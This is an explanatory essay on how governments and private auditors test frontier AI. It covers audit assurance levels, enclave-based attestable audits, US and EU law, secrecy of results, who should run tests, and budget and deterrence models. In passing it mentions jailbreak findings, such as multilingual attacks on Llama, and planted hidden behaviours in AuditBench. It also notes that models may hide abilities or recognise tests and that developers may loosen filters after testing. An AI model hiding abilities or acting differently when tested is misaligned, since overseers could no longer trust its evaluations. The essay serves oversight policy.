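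When the paper came out, only AAL-1 was achievable. The paper predicted that AAL-2 would be ready by mid-2026 and the top two levels possibly in 2027, if companies and governments invested in the methods. METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic probably came closest to AAL-2, because it took 11 weeks and drew on interviews and internal data.

Higher audit levels cover the whole company, because an auditor can be right about one product and wrong about the overall risk. The flagship chatbot may be safe while an internal version has more tools and fewer filters. The company may also change a filter after the audit, or secure its public service but leave its model weights poorly protected. No level covers AI in general, so a government that bought only audits would still need generic testing to know which abilities to worry about.

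The levels are a proposal, and the paper doesn't measure how many more problems an AAL-2 audit finds than an AAL-1 audit. Several of its many authors work for organisations that do such assessments. Still, the scale would make it harder for a company to pass off a three-week test as a full audit. The paper also recommends that auditors count an unjustified refusal of access against a company, as auditors in other fields do.

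Audit findings also go out of date at different speeds. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) judge that findings about a model become outdated fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks, and that findings about who may approve a release last longest. A regulator reading a year-old audit could probably still use the part on decision-making but should ignore the jailbreak results.

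### Proving which model was tested

However good the test, the regulator has to trust that the developer supplied the right model. Handing over the weights would help, but the developer fears theft, and testers don't want to hand over their questions. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) presents a design that keeps both the weights and the questions secret.

The method uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint calculated from a file. Changing the file changes the fingerprint, and nobody can work out the file from the fingerprint. The test runs in an *enclave*, a sealed part of a computer whose memory is encrypted so that even the machine's operator can't read it.

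1. The enclave starts and produces a signed description of the software it is running. The signature comes from a secret key in the chip, so both sides can check it with the hardware company.
2. The developer sends the encrypted model, and the tester sends the encrypted questions and marking program. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
3. The enclave runs the test and signs a record that links the hash of the model and the hash of the test to the score.
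4. The signed record goes into a public log.
5. When customers later use the product, it also runs in an enclave. This enclave calculates the hash of the model it has loaded and stops if the hash doesn't match the record.

The fifth step prevents the kind of switch that happened with Llama 4 Maverick. Without it, customers could be using a different model from the one whose score is on record.

The prototype was slow because it ran on ordinary processors without graphics chips. It handled 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on a graphics chip outside an enclave, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. At that speed, one attempt at an AISI cyber task with the usual cap of 2.5 million tokens would take about 16 days. The team also had to compress its small model, a version of Llama 3.1. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the uncompressed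 one.

Speed is much less of a problem now. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that a well-configured enclave spanning up to eight graphics chips slowed a model's answers by about 1–3%. They work for Confidential.ai, and they did not test security.

In August 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) announced a double-blind test of one of its commercial models. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, Singapore AISI and AVERI, an AI auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with unpublished questions. They couldn't see the model's weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers. OpenMined, the nonprofit that made PySyft, has an agreement with NIST to use the software in AI evaluations.

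Both sides still have to trust the hardware. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a guide to one chip maker's enclaves, explains that the signature proves which program the enclave loaded, but not that the program is correct. Users also have to trust the chip maker and whoever physically hosts the machine. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks, disclosed by researchers in 2025, that extract secrets through a device placed between a computer and its memory chips. The owner of a guarded data centre could install such a device much more easily than an outsider could. The Gemini test ran on Google's own cloud, so the testers had to trust the company they were testing. Nothing suggests that Google interfered, but a regulator investigating a company it distrusts should use machines hosted by someone else.

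The method can't show that a test is good or that the model didn't recognise it as a test. It also suits a model better than a whole product. The shop's refund agent depends on a payment service and customer records outside the enclave, and changes to either would not alter the hash.

### What California and New York require

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Singer and Phillips-Robins (2025) explain in *California Just Passed the First U.S. Frontier AI Law* that it requires large developers to publish a framework for limiting catastrophic risks and report certain safety incidents, and that it protects whistleblowers at AI companies. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026), it applies to developers of leading models with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish safety frameworks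 and report critical incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation.

Most of the evidence these laws produce is the developer's own statements. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) objects that California holds companies to their commitments but has no systematic way to check them. Enforcement depends on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. The group was campaigning against using SB 53 as a national model, but it is right about this gap. Incident reporting is also incomplete, since California's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach.

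*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer was Scott Singer, defends the law as a first step. Companies know the most about their models, so the state lets them design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies check their claims. The Carnegie team wants California to do three more things to make this work:

- build up the organisations that evaluate AI and check companies' claims
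- make sure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government
- prepare for AI that automates AI research

The state also has to decide which companies to cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how to sort incident reports. The level of detail seems to me the most important choice, because a company that promises only "appropriate testing" can hardly break that promise, and a verifier would have nothing to check.

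In September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed one law setting standards for independent verification organisations and another creating a registry of evaluators, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026). Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise on what counts as an adequate audit. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a state legislator behind both laws, points out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they evaluate, which can be a conflict of interest. Illinois has gone further in one respect by requiring annual independent audits of large developers from 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

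### When the government keeps the results

Governments also hold evidence that others may want to check. ISED Canada argues that evaluators, including government ones, should be as open as possible by default, because results that nobody can examine are hard to trust, compare or use in decisions. They should at least publish the purpose of a test, its method, the exact version and settings tested, its limitations and any conflicts of interest. They should hold back only three things:

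- test questions that contain dangerous information
- details of successful attacks that would help someone misuse a model
- enough of the test set to keep it out of future training data

How much to share also depends on the reader. The public can have a general description of an attack, trusted governments can have more detail under suitable controls, and the developer needs the full details to fix the problem.

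The US government has been much less open. In June 2026 officials including the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, told CAISSI to stop publishing its model assessments while the government implemented Trump's executive order on AI testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. CAISSI continued testing internally. Members of Congress began asking about the halt in August, and CAISSI had still not resumed publication in November.

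AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that month, citing two former officials who did not want to be named, that CAISI's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could politicise the centre's decisions, or that its findings could be softened to please the AI industry. Others think that closer ties to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, told AP that treating model safety as a national security matter leads to secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights.

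There is no public evidence that anyone has altered a CAISSI finding, but outsiders could not detect a change as long as the centre publishes nothing about the models it tests. National security can justify withholding a method for breaking into power stations, but it is a poor reason to withhold every assessment.

The secrecy began before this year. In October 2024, about 40 researchers spent two days attacking AI systems in an exercise run by NIST and found 139 ways around the systems' safeguards. According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, NIST never published the report, and people familiar with it said the aim was to avoid conflict with the incoming Trump administration. A former NIST employee said publishing such studies had been very difficult under President Biden too. One attack got Meta's Llama to share information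 about joining terrorist groups when users asked in languages such as Marathi. Under the Canadian rules, NIST could have withheld the wording of such attacks and still published the finding that some categories in its own risk framework were too vague to use. That finding would have helped every tester without endangering anyone.

### Why product findings often stay secret

Generic results are usually easy to publish. AISI's trend report pools many models, so it doesn't give attackers instructions or embarrass any particular company. Outsiders can also check such results with their own tests, as METR in effect did for AISI's cyber trend with its work on software tasks. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, has been inviting comments on a draft guide to uplift studies even while CAISI's model assessments are halted.

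A finding about one product may describe a working attack on something millions of people use. It may also rest on trade secrets, and a company that gave access voluntarily can refuse next time if the publicity hurts it. Testers therefore often take such findings to the developer. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* describes experts who find weaknesses in leading systems and help companies fix them. Some of these findings later appear in the companies' own documents. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that OpenAI's document on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses that AISI found. This is better than not publishing the findings at all, but the developer chooses the wording.

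Some findings about specific products can be made public. The US road safety agency publishes crash-test results for individual car models, since knowing how a car crumples doesn't help anyone cause a crash. NIST published its analysis of particular facial recognition systems in 2019 for much the same reason. A government could publish findings about a chatbot's accuracy or bias, and withhold only the weaknesses that someone could exploit.

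When a product finding stays secret, the public again has to rely on a statement, this time from the government. If AISI or CAISI announced that a chatbot's filters were adequate, independent researchers could attack the chatbot themselves, but they couldn't tell whether the official test was any good. A second government institute could repeat the test confidentially. Testers can also publish how long an attack took without describing it, as AISI did with its universal jailbreaks.

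A government could also publish the hash of its full report on the day it finishes, then release the report once the company has fixed the weakness. Anyone could then recalculate the hash and confirm that nobody had rewritten the findings in the meantime.

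## Who should run which tests

A government that needs a test done can use its own staff, hire a private firm, or require the developer to hire one. Government staff have no commercial reason to please the developer, but there are few of them. Private firms can often move faster, but they may depend on the companies they test. Regulators of aircraft, power plants and company accounts have faced the same choice for decades, so researchers have looked to them for guidance.

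### How other industries divide the work

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems. Eight are American and cover approval of civil aircraft, radio devices and medical software; cybersecurity at nuclear plants, government contractors and large electricity networks; and checks on company accounts and securities products. The ninth is the EU's auditing of large online platforms. The paper scores each system on seven factors, using a rough measure for each factor.

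| Factor | Rough measure |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the risks | Length of international standards, and the share still in development |
| Harm to outsiders | Ratings in a national risk register |
| Public attention | Google News results over five years |
| Market size and concentration | Industry revenue and how firms share it |
| Cost of checking | How invasive the audit is |
| Sensitivity of the information | Government secrecy classification |
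| Rarity of the skills | Auditors' salaries |

Across the nine systems, public bodies did more of the work where the audit was *critical*, meaning that the harm, the uncertainty, the cost of checking and the sensitivity of the information were high. They also did more in markets with few firms. Nuclear cybersecurity, for example, had 43 million news results, a typical analyst's salary of $122,000 and possible harm rated catastrophic. Public bodies collect and judge the evidence there, with help from the plants' own staff. Radio devices are numerous and much less dangerous, so private auditors test them and officials mainly supervise the auditors.

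Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into three steps for policymakers:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. A company should choose its own auditor only if people understand the risks well and the test procedure is standard.
2. Ask who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms have the advantage when there are many audits and none needs secret information.
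3. Pick the kind of auditor that fits: a public body, a private auditor whom the government appoints, one whom the company chooses, or the company's own staff.

Under one proposal for the most advanced AI, public bodies would take a direct part in tests that concern critical risks and need sensitive information or more than black-box access. Private auditors could run standard black-box benchmarks and most governance and security audits, which resemble auditors' existing work in other industries. Officials would accredit these auditors and punish bad work.

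Public bodies would need hundreds of staff for this in a jurisdiction as large as the US or the EU. Stein and colleagues reached this estimate by scaling the staff numbers of existing American regulators to the size of the US generative AI industry, then $25 billion. They expected up to a dozen people to work on a single threat. Most of them would be technical specialists, who make up more than 70% of auditing teams at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). For comparison, *Frontier AI Auditing* put the UK institute at over 100 technical staff in late 2025 and METR at between 21 and 50 employees. Stein and colleagues' estimate is very rough, because the number of audits may not grow with revenue and the industry is much larger now.

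The study also describes how industries divide the work but does not measure whether the division keeps people safe. Aviation had some of the heaviest public involvement of the nine industries, yet *Frontier AI Auditing* cites the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as a warning about letting a manufacturer certify itself. A regulator can have a large formal role and still leave the important checks to the company.

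The division can also change over time. In aviation and several of the other industries, officials learned by doing audits themselves, wrote standard guidelines, and later handed some of the work to private auditors. A government that never runs difficult tests itself may therefore struggle to supervise the firms that run them.

### A benchmark and a refund agent

Running a chemistry benchmark on 30 models is a generic task. It is critical because the possible harm is severe and hard to predict. But it is cheap and mostly automatic, it needs only ordinary access, and only the questions are sensitive. A government could help write the questions, keep them secret, let a contractor run the benchmark, and have its own experts judge what the scores mean. Scale AI and CAISSI divided the work on DualChem in a similar way.

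Testing the shop's refund agent is a system-specific task. Stein and colleagues left out audits of finished products, so applying their steps here extends their method. If the agent fails, the shop or its customers lose some money. An auditor needs only the agent's outputs and the payment records, and thousands of shops may have similar agents. Private auditors are the obvious choice to run these tests, with a public body setting the standard and rechecking a sample of their work.

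Governments should also run some system-specific tests themselves. Testing whether a popular chatbot's filters stop questions about pathogens is as system-specific as the refund test, but a government should do it because a successful attack would be dangerous to reveal and only a few companies sell such chatbots. In deciding who should run a test, how dangerous and secret the work is matters more than whether the result covers one product or many.

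### Who should write the tests

An organisation can run a test it did not write. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, compares four ways to get a new test.

| Who develops the test | Advantages | Drawbacks |
|---|---|---|
| A government institute | Independent, secure, can use classified information | Expensive, and does little to build up outside evaluators |
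| An institute with hired experts | Adds specialist skills and keeps oversight easy | Expensive, and takes coordination |
| Outsiders with a grant | More evaluators, more room for experiments and replication | Harder for officials to check the quality |
| The AI company | Expert and cost-effective | Conflict of interest, little oversight |

One proposal is to work out who could develop the test, then choose the most suitable candidate. The proposed criteria include cost, urgency and subject expertise. Access to classified information and the model probably matters most at the start, because an organisation without it can't do the work, however good its staff are. Among the organisations that remain, the choice depends mainly on speed, independence and how easily someone else could verify the test. A company could reasonably write a test for its own model if officials would soon notice that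 the test didn't work.

For example, Thurnherr and colleagues would have government institutes write the test of whether a model gives detailed instructions for advanced bioweapons, because the test's developers may need classified information and deep access to the model. An uplift study that uses only unclassified information mainly needs expertise in biology, so they would fund several outside groups to develop it and perhaps also require AI companies to develop tests that others can verify.

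Outside groups are well suited to writing many generic tests because they can do so without access to the models that will be tested. But testers often have to adapt elicitation to each model by trial and error, which can take as much access as running the test. For a model-level test of dangerous abilities, it therefore makes sense for the same team to develop the elicitation and run the test.

Outside groups will still need access for some of their work, and Thurnherr and colleagues suggest that public bodies negotiate it for them. An evaluator who got access through the government would have less reason to keep a developer happy. Thurnherr and colleagues also warn that relying on one institute leaves a country with a single point of failure if the institute's budget is cut. Some of them worked at Apollo Research and SecureBio, which could benefit from grants, but the warning is sensible.

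### The case for private auditors

*Frontier AI Auditing* goes further and proposes that private organisations, including nonprofits, do most of the auditing of leading AI companies, even when it needs deep access. Governments would set minimum standards for auditors, accredit them and punish negligence, much as they do for financial auditors. The proposal differs from that of Stein and colleagues mainly on who should do the most sensitive tests. The papers don't represent rival camps, since Robert Trager is an author of all three, though a listed author of *Frontier AI Auditing* need not agree with everything in it.

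The paper's practical argument is that most governments struggle to hire and keep enough experts, and to adapt as quickly as the companies do. This is true of many countries but less so of the UK, whose institute has more technical staff than METR has employees. According to the paper, the US testing centre had far fewer resources than the UK's, so its weakness may be due more to a lack of money than to being a public body.

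The other argument is that governments already make the rules, enforce them and use AI for national security, so if they also did all the auditing, nobody else could check their conclusions. The White House's order that CAISSI stop publishing its model assessments has strengthened this argument since the paper came out. Private auditors could have kept publishing, but a company can also keep important evidence out of a public report, as METR found at Anthropic.

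Public testers can also overlook things. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, point out that NIST tested facial recognition regularly for years but measured differences between demographic groups only after the outside *Gender Shades* audit. That is a good reason to have several kinds of auditor, but it doesn't show that private auditors should do the white-box tests.

### When the company pays the auditor

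The main objection to private auditing is that an auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Raji and colleagues surveyed 13 American audit systems, from organic food to nursing homes. In all six that used private third-party auditors, the audited company chose and paid them. All six required accreditation, but only two made auditors rotate between clients. They write that if the company also decides what the auditor may examine, and little follow-up is required, the audit may be no better than an internal one.

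They cite several studies of what payment does to auditors:

- Car owners were less likely to return to an emissions-testing station that had failed their vehicle.
- Stations with more chances to sell owners other services passed more cars that should have failed.
- In nearly 17,000 audits of suppliers, auditors were more lenient with businesses they had inspected before.
- In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when they were paid from a common pool instead of by the firms they audited.

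The trial is the strongest evidence because it assigned auditors to arrangements at random. None of these studies concerns AI, but AI auditors face the same temptation in a smaller market. Financial rules often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditor's fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* concedes that an auditor who specialises in leading AI companies may be unable to stay below such a limit, because there are so few such companies.

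The paper therefore calls for research on other ways to pay, such as industry levies, insurers or a regulator-run fund, but doesn't recommend a particular one. The simplest is probably a levy on developers, with a public body choosing the auditor for each job. This would use private expertise without letting the company choose its own auditor. It would also give the public body a lot of influence over auditors, so part of the argument about power would still apply.

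### Paying for good audits

Auditors don't become good just because companies stop paying them. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models the problem as a game with 50 auditors and 50 AI companies. Each auditor decides whether to invest in good tools. A good auditor catches an unsafe company 60% of the time, and a poor one never does. Good tools are expensive, so without government help a good auditor makes a loss of 1 and a poor one breaks even. Companies can see how good their auditor is before they decide whether to work safely, but the government can't see auditor quality. Over time, auditors and companies copy whichever of their peers earn more.

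Suppose the government pays an auditor 1.2 for each unsafe company it catches. Companies with a good auditor become safe, so the good auditor catches nobody and loses 1, while the poor auditor still breaks even. If the companies stay unsafe, the good auditor still loses money on average, since 0.6 × 1.2 − 1 = −0.28. Good auditors disappear, and the companies become unsafe again.

Bova's alternative is to pay every auditor 1.2 and take the money back if the government finds that the auditor missed an unsafe company. Good tools cost an auditor an extra 1 in this example. When companies behave safely only for good auditors, a good auditor keeps the payment and earns 0.2, while a poor one loses it and earns nothing. The payment only has to be larger than the extra cost of good tools.

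The scheme works only if the government can find the failures that auditors missed, so it still needs testers and incident reports of its own. The gains also shrink when the model contains ten AI companies instead of 50, and ten is closer to the number of leading developers. Because the model's payoffs are invented, governments can use it as a reason not to pay auditors only for what they catch, but not to decide how much to pay.

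Bova also compares private auditors with a government regulator that is equally good at catching unsafe companies. The regulator deters more unsafe behaviour, but it also slows companies down when the risk is too small to justify it. Private auditors tend to stop investing in those cases because the work is unprofitable. This advantage matters little when an accident would mostly hurt outsiders, because overregulation is then no longer an important concern in the model. The game therefore somewhat supports direct public testing for catastrophic risks, which Stein and colleagues also want, and private auditing where less is at stake.

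### How the law divides the work

The EU already divides supervision between its AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models and can test them under Article 92, and national authorities, which oversee most high-risk systems, such as hiring tools.

An amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, moved supervision of some products to the AI Office. According to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026), the Office alone now supervises a system built on a general-purpose model if the same company or group made both. A developer's own chatbot therefore normally falls to the AI Office, while a refund agent that a shop builds on another company's model falls to a national authority. The Office can carry out inspections remotely or on site. CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* adds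 that the Office also covers AI in very large online platforms and search engines. Its sole authority doesn't extend to AI in banks, courts, policing or border control, or to products with their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI that is a safety component of a regulated product. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national supervision. The AI Office gained its powers in August 2026, so Europe will have a working supervisor for models at least 16 months before the AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems apply. Other laws, such as those on discrimination and data protection, still apply to these systems.

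Many regulated products also need approval from a *notified body*, an independent certifier approved by national authorities. The EU thus combines public testing of a few powerful models with outside certification of many ordinary products, roughly as the three steps recommend. A manufacturer can sometimes skip the certifier, if the law for its product allows this and it has followed official standards covering all the AI requirements.

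Illinois relies on outside auditors even for the most powerful models. The state's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year from 2028. Illinois is the first state to require this, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. How much the audits reveal will depend on who appoints the auditors, what they may see and which assurance level they reach.

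"Independent" can also be defined loosely. Raji and colleagues note that the European Commission's proposal for the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, counted auditors as independent even though the platform chose and paid them. If developers choose their auditors in Illinois, the state should at least recheck some of the audits itself.

### A general model inside a regulated product

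Suppose a company makes a home dialysis machine whose voice assistant runs on another company's general-purpose model. The AI Office supervises the model, and the medical device system covers the machine. The developer updates the model, and the assistant starts leaving out a warning when patients ask about changing the settings. The AI Office is looking for large-scale dangers and has little reason to notice. The certifier approved the machine before the update and may not know about the change.

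The assistant might not count as high-risk. Under the amended Act, a feature used only for user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger people's health or safety. The manufacturer decides what the feature is for and may say that the assistant only explains the menus, even though patients will also ask it about their symptoms.

If the machine does count as high-risk, its maker and the model's developer must agree in writing what information and technical access the developer will provide. This agreement is the main legal link between the two levels, but it binds the two companies, not their supervisors. A small manufacturer may also have little power to demand more than a large developer offers. The rules are weaker still when someone adapts another company's AI system for a high-risk use. The original company must normally help with documents and testing, but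 not if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one.

Under the AI Act as passed in 2024, a national authority investigating a suspected problem can ask the AI Office for information about a model if it can't get that information itself. This is useful after a patient has been hurt, but it doesn't give the certifier notice of an ordinary update.

*Frontier AI Auditing* argues that an audit of a company that builds on a leading model is fully credible only if somebody has audited the model too. Auditing the model isn't enough either. With the dialysis machine, for example, the danger comes from what patients ask and what the machine lets them change. The AI Office could tell certifiers in confidence what it knows about the model's weaknesses. Device makers could insist on notice before each model update, and on keeping the old version running until the certifier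 has repeated the most important tests.

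## How to divide a limited testing budget

AP reports that the US government gives CAISSI $10 million a year, about one-eighth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives. CAISSI received the same amount in each of the two previous fiscal years, according to FedScoop. Transformer puts this year's total at about $15 million because CAISSI also has a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. AISI received £240 million from the British government in 2025 and has an annual budget of about £66 million, according to Mint's *AI oversight*. The government has since promised it another £120 million for testing and research, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026).

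A bill in the US House of Representatives would give CAISSI $20 million a year, but its sponsor, Jay Obernolte, thinks the need is closer to $100 million. The think tank IFP estimates that CAISSI needs at least $84 million a year to do everything assigned to it in the government's AI Action Plan. *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*, a proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), describes an enlarged centre that would cost $67–155 million a year, plus $155–275 million to set up. IFP and FAS both want Congress to spend more, and their estimates cover more than testing. But even if CAISSI needs only half of IFP's estimate, the bill would provide less than half of what it needs.

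### Starting from the decision

France's INESIA advises evaluators with limited resources to start from the decision a test will inform. According to AISI, it also recommends running lightweight tests first to see whether anything needs a closer look, and stating the limitations in any report.

Suppose a regulator worries about any AI model that can solve at least half of a set of cyberattack tasks, and one model has already solved 80%. Another month of elicitation might raise the score to 90%, but the regulator would do nothing differently. If testers instead spent the month attacking the filters of a chatbot built on that model, they might find a weakness that the company has to fix before launch.

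The French advice is harder to apply to generic research, which often isn't meant to inform a particular decision. When NIST developed the facial recognition data and methods that the *Gender Shades* project later built on, its staff could hardly have named the decisions that would follow.

A rule from foreign aid is more useful here. According to Devpolicy Blog's *Use it or produce it* (2026), Dean Karlan, a former chief economist of the US aid agency USAID, wants agencies to consider how much future spending the evidence could influence and how little they already know when they set evaluation budgets. He thinks it is a mistake to set these budgets as a share of a programme's cost. He would have agencies spend less where the politics are settled and nobody is likely to use the findings. By the same reasoning, a government should pay for generic research when it will improve many later tests,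 current tests are poor and officials are free to act on the results. A method that an institute has to keep secret is worth less by this rule, because it improves only that institute's tests.

### A worked example

In this example with invented figures, an institute has 100 units of money for the year, and testing one system costs 5. Each system it tests has one dangerous fault, which a test finds 30% of the time. The institute can spend 40 of those units on generic research, such as developing a better way to attack filters, which improves all its tests that year.

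| How the institute spends 100 units | Tests | Chance that a test finds the fault | Faults found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on system tests | 20 | 30% | 6 |
| 40 on research that works well | 12 | 60% | 7.2 |
| 40 on research that works less well | 12 | 45% | 5.4 |

The research uses money that would have funded eight tests, so it is worth doing only if the remaining 12 tests find more than six faults, which requires a catch rate above 50%. In general, research that takes a share *s* of the budget has to multiply the catch rate by more than 1/(1 − *s*). That is about 1.67 when research takes 40% of the budget and 1.11 when it takes 10%. Research that takes 10% would be worth doing even if it raised the catch rate only from 30% to 34%.

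Tools can improve detection by about this much. In AuditBench, the best tools raised an AI agent's rate of finding hidden behaviours from 35.5% to 52–58%. By the formula, they would be worth using if they took less than about 32–39% of the budget. However, researchers had planted those behaviours, and real faults may be harder to find.

The starting catch rate also matters. If tests already found 60% of faults, research costing 40 units would have to raise that to 100% just to break even. Institutes should therefore spend research money on what testers do badly, such as finding abilities that a model hides. Checking whether a shop's AI agent refunds the right customers needs much less new research.

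### What changes the answer

The same research is less worthwhile with a smaller budget. An institute with 50 units could run ten tests and find three faults on average. If it paid for the research, it could run only two tests and would find 1.2 faults on average, even at the doubled catch rate. The research increases the number of faults found within the year only if the budget is above 80 units. An institute with 800 units and enough faulty systems to test would find about 91 faults with the research and 48 without it.

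The smaller institute does best when the richer one pays to develop a method and then shares it. With 100 units, the smaller institute can then run all 20 tests at the higher catch rate and find 12 faults. CAISSI therefore has good reason to use the methods that AISI and other members of the international network publish, and to save its own money for work they can't do, such as classified tests. If every institute did this, nobody would develop new methods, so the largest institutes should pay for most of that research.

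Research is more attractive when there are few systems to test. If only ten systems matter, the institute can test them all once for 50 units and find three faults. Repeating the same tests with the remaining money would probably miss many of the same faults, but spending 40 units on the research first would raise the number found to six. A regulator responsible for thousands of shop chatbots will never have money left after testing every system once, but a well-funded institute that tests only leading models could soon be in that position, because few companies make them.

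How long a new method keeps working can matter more than its initial catch rate. If developers learn to beat it after six months, the institute might run six tests at a 60% catch rate and six at 30%, and find 5.4 faults, fewer than it would have found without the research. If the method lasts three years, the institute pays for the research once and finds 31.2 faults instead of 18. Even with the less successful research, which has a 45% catch rate, it would then find 23.4. Three years may be too hopeful for cyber tests, since the best models had solved nearly all of AISI's longest tasks by 2026.

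Developers can also hide faults from outside tests, for example by loosening a filter after the test. Suppose half the faults are hidden this way. System tests alone would then find three faults, and research that doubles the catch rate would raise this to 3.6. The institute could instead spend the 40 units on staff who read the company's logs and check which version is on sale. If this exposed every hidden fault to ordinary tests, those tests would also find 3.6. Doing both would leave money for only four tests, which would find 2.4. A law requiring developers to hand over logs might save much of the cost of negotiating for them, so governments can sometimes improve testing more cheaply by changing the law than by raising the budget.

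The example counts all faults equally, but a fault that helps somebody make a pathogen matters more than hundreds of wrong refunds. The example also leaves out the other benefits of generic research, such as helping ministers plan cyber defences.

### Testing as a deterrent

Testing can prevent harm without finding any faults if developers behave better because they expect a test. Suppose a company gains *G* by skipping a safeguard. The government tests its system with probability *a*, the test finds the problem with probability *d*, and the fine is *F*. Cheating doesn't pay, on average, if

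*a* × *d* × *F* > *G*

If the gain from cheating is 10 and the fine is 50, tests that find 30% of faults deter it only if the government tests more than 67% of systems, because 10 / (0.3 × 50) = 0.67. If tests find 60% of faults, the government needs to test only a little more than 33% of systems.

Whether a government can afford to deter cheating can therefore depend on research into better tests. Suppose 30 developers each have one system. With the old method, the institute has to test 21 of them, which costs 105 units and exceeds its budget. With the better method it has to test only 11, which costs 95 units, including 40 for the research, and fits the budget. If tests find 20% of faults or fewer, even testing every system won't deter cheating, and the government needs better tests or larger fines.

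The formula is less useful to institutes that can't fine anyone. AISI and CAISI can threaten companies with little beyond bad publicity, and they lose even that threat if they keep the results secret. The EU can fine developers, but releasing a leading model a few months early may be worth more than the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught.

*Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) studies the same problem for a benefits office whose applicants may hide their savings. The office announces how often it will check each kind of claim, and applicants then make whichever claim pays best. A check always exposes a false claim, so *d* is 1. The paper gives a fast method for calculating audit rates that are close to the best possible. Sometimes no exact best rate exists. Applicants might still lie at the break-even rate, where they neither gain nor lose by lying,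 so the office has to check slightly more often than that.

If fines are similar, the most valuable claims need the highest audit rates to remove the incentive to lie. A developer that claims its model is too weak to be dangerous may avoid the cost of strict safeguards, so governments should check such claims especially often. Das and colleagues also find that the office gains nothing by waiting to see the claims before it sets its audit rates. This result assumes that no single applicant affects the overall pattern of claims. There are only a few leading AI developers, so a government should probably be ready to change its plans when one makes a surprising claim.

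### When developers respond to the plan

*Differentially Private Auditing Under Strategic Response* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) shows that dividing audits in proportion to harm isn't always best if the developer can see the plan and move its safety work to the areas the auditor plans to check.

In this game, the auditor receives statistics about several kinds of harm. Each statistic contains random noise to protect the people in the data, a technique called *differential privacy*. The auditor divides a limited amount of precision, and the staff time for following up bad results, among the statistics. The developer then chooses how much effort to put into reducing each harm, trying to minimise its own costs plus the harm the auditor is likely to notice.

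In one example, three harms are equal in size, but society cares three times as much about the first as about each of the others. If the auditor treats them equally, the developer reduces each to about 84% of its original level. If the auditor instead gives the first harm 60% of the follow-up time and 80% of the precision, the developer cuts that harm to 69% but leaves the other two at 95%. Compared with equal treatment, total harm weighted by how much society cares falls by about 5%. Burnat and Davidson's main measure, which gives more weight to harm the auditor can't see well, falls by 17%. Much of that improvement comes from the auditor seeing more of the most important harm, rather than from the developer doing less damage.

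Concentrating on the most serious harm works in this example, but Burnat and Davidson construct another in which dividing the budget in proportion to harm is not the best choice. In simulations where society cared about some harms more than others, their method beat a division based on those priorities by 13–20% on their main measure. An hour of auditing is most useful where it changes what the developer does, which depends partly on how easily the developer can reduce the harm. The percentages come from synthetic data and assume that a trusted body adds the noise. The warning that developers will neglect whatever the auditor neglects probably applies more widely.

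Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Forgetting*, found that an auditor and the company it inspects can both do better when the auditor announces how intensively it will inspect than when it keeps this secret. In their game, people ask an AI company to delete their data. The company has to remove the data's influence from its trained model, which makes the model slightly worse, so the company is tempted to do the job badly. The auditor chooses how many checks to run and fines the company if any of them fails.

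The auditor got more from its budget when it announced the number of checks first than when the company had to guess, and the company also did better. Compared with an existing method, the auditor's payoff rose by up to 2,549% and the company's by up to 75%. These payoffs are abstract, so the direction of the change matters more than its size.

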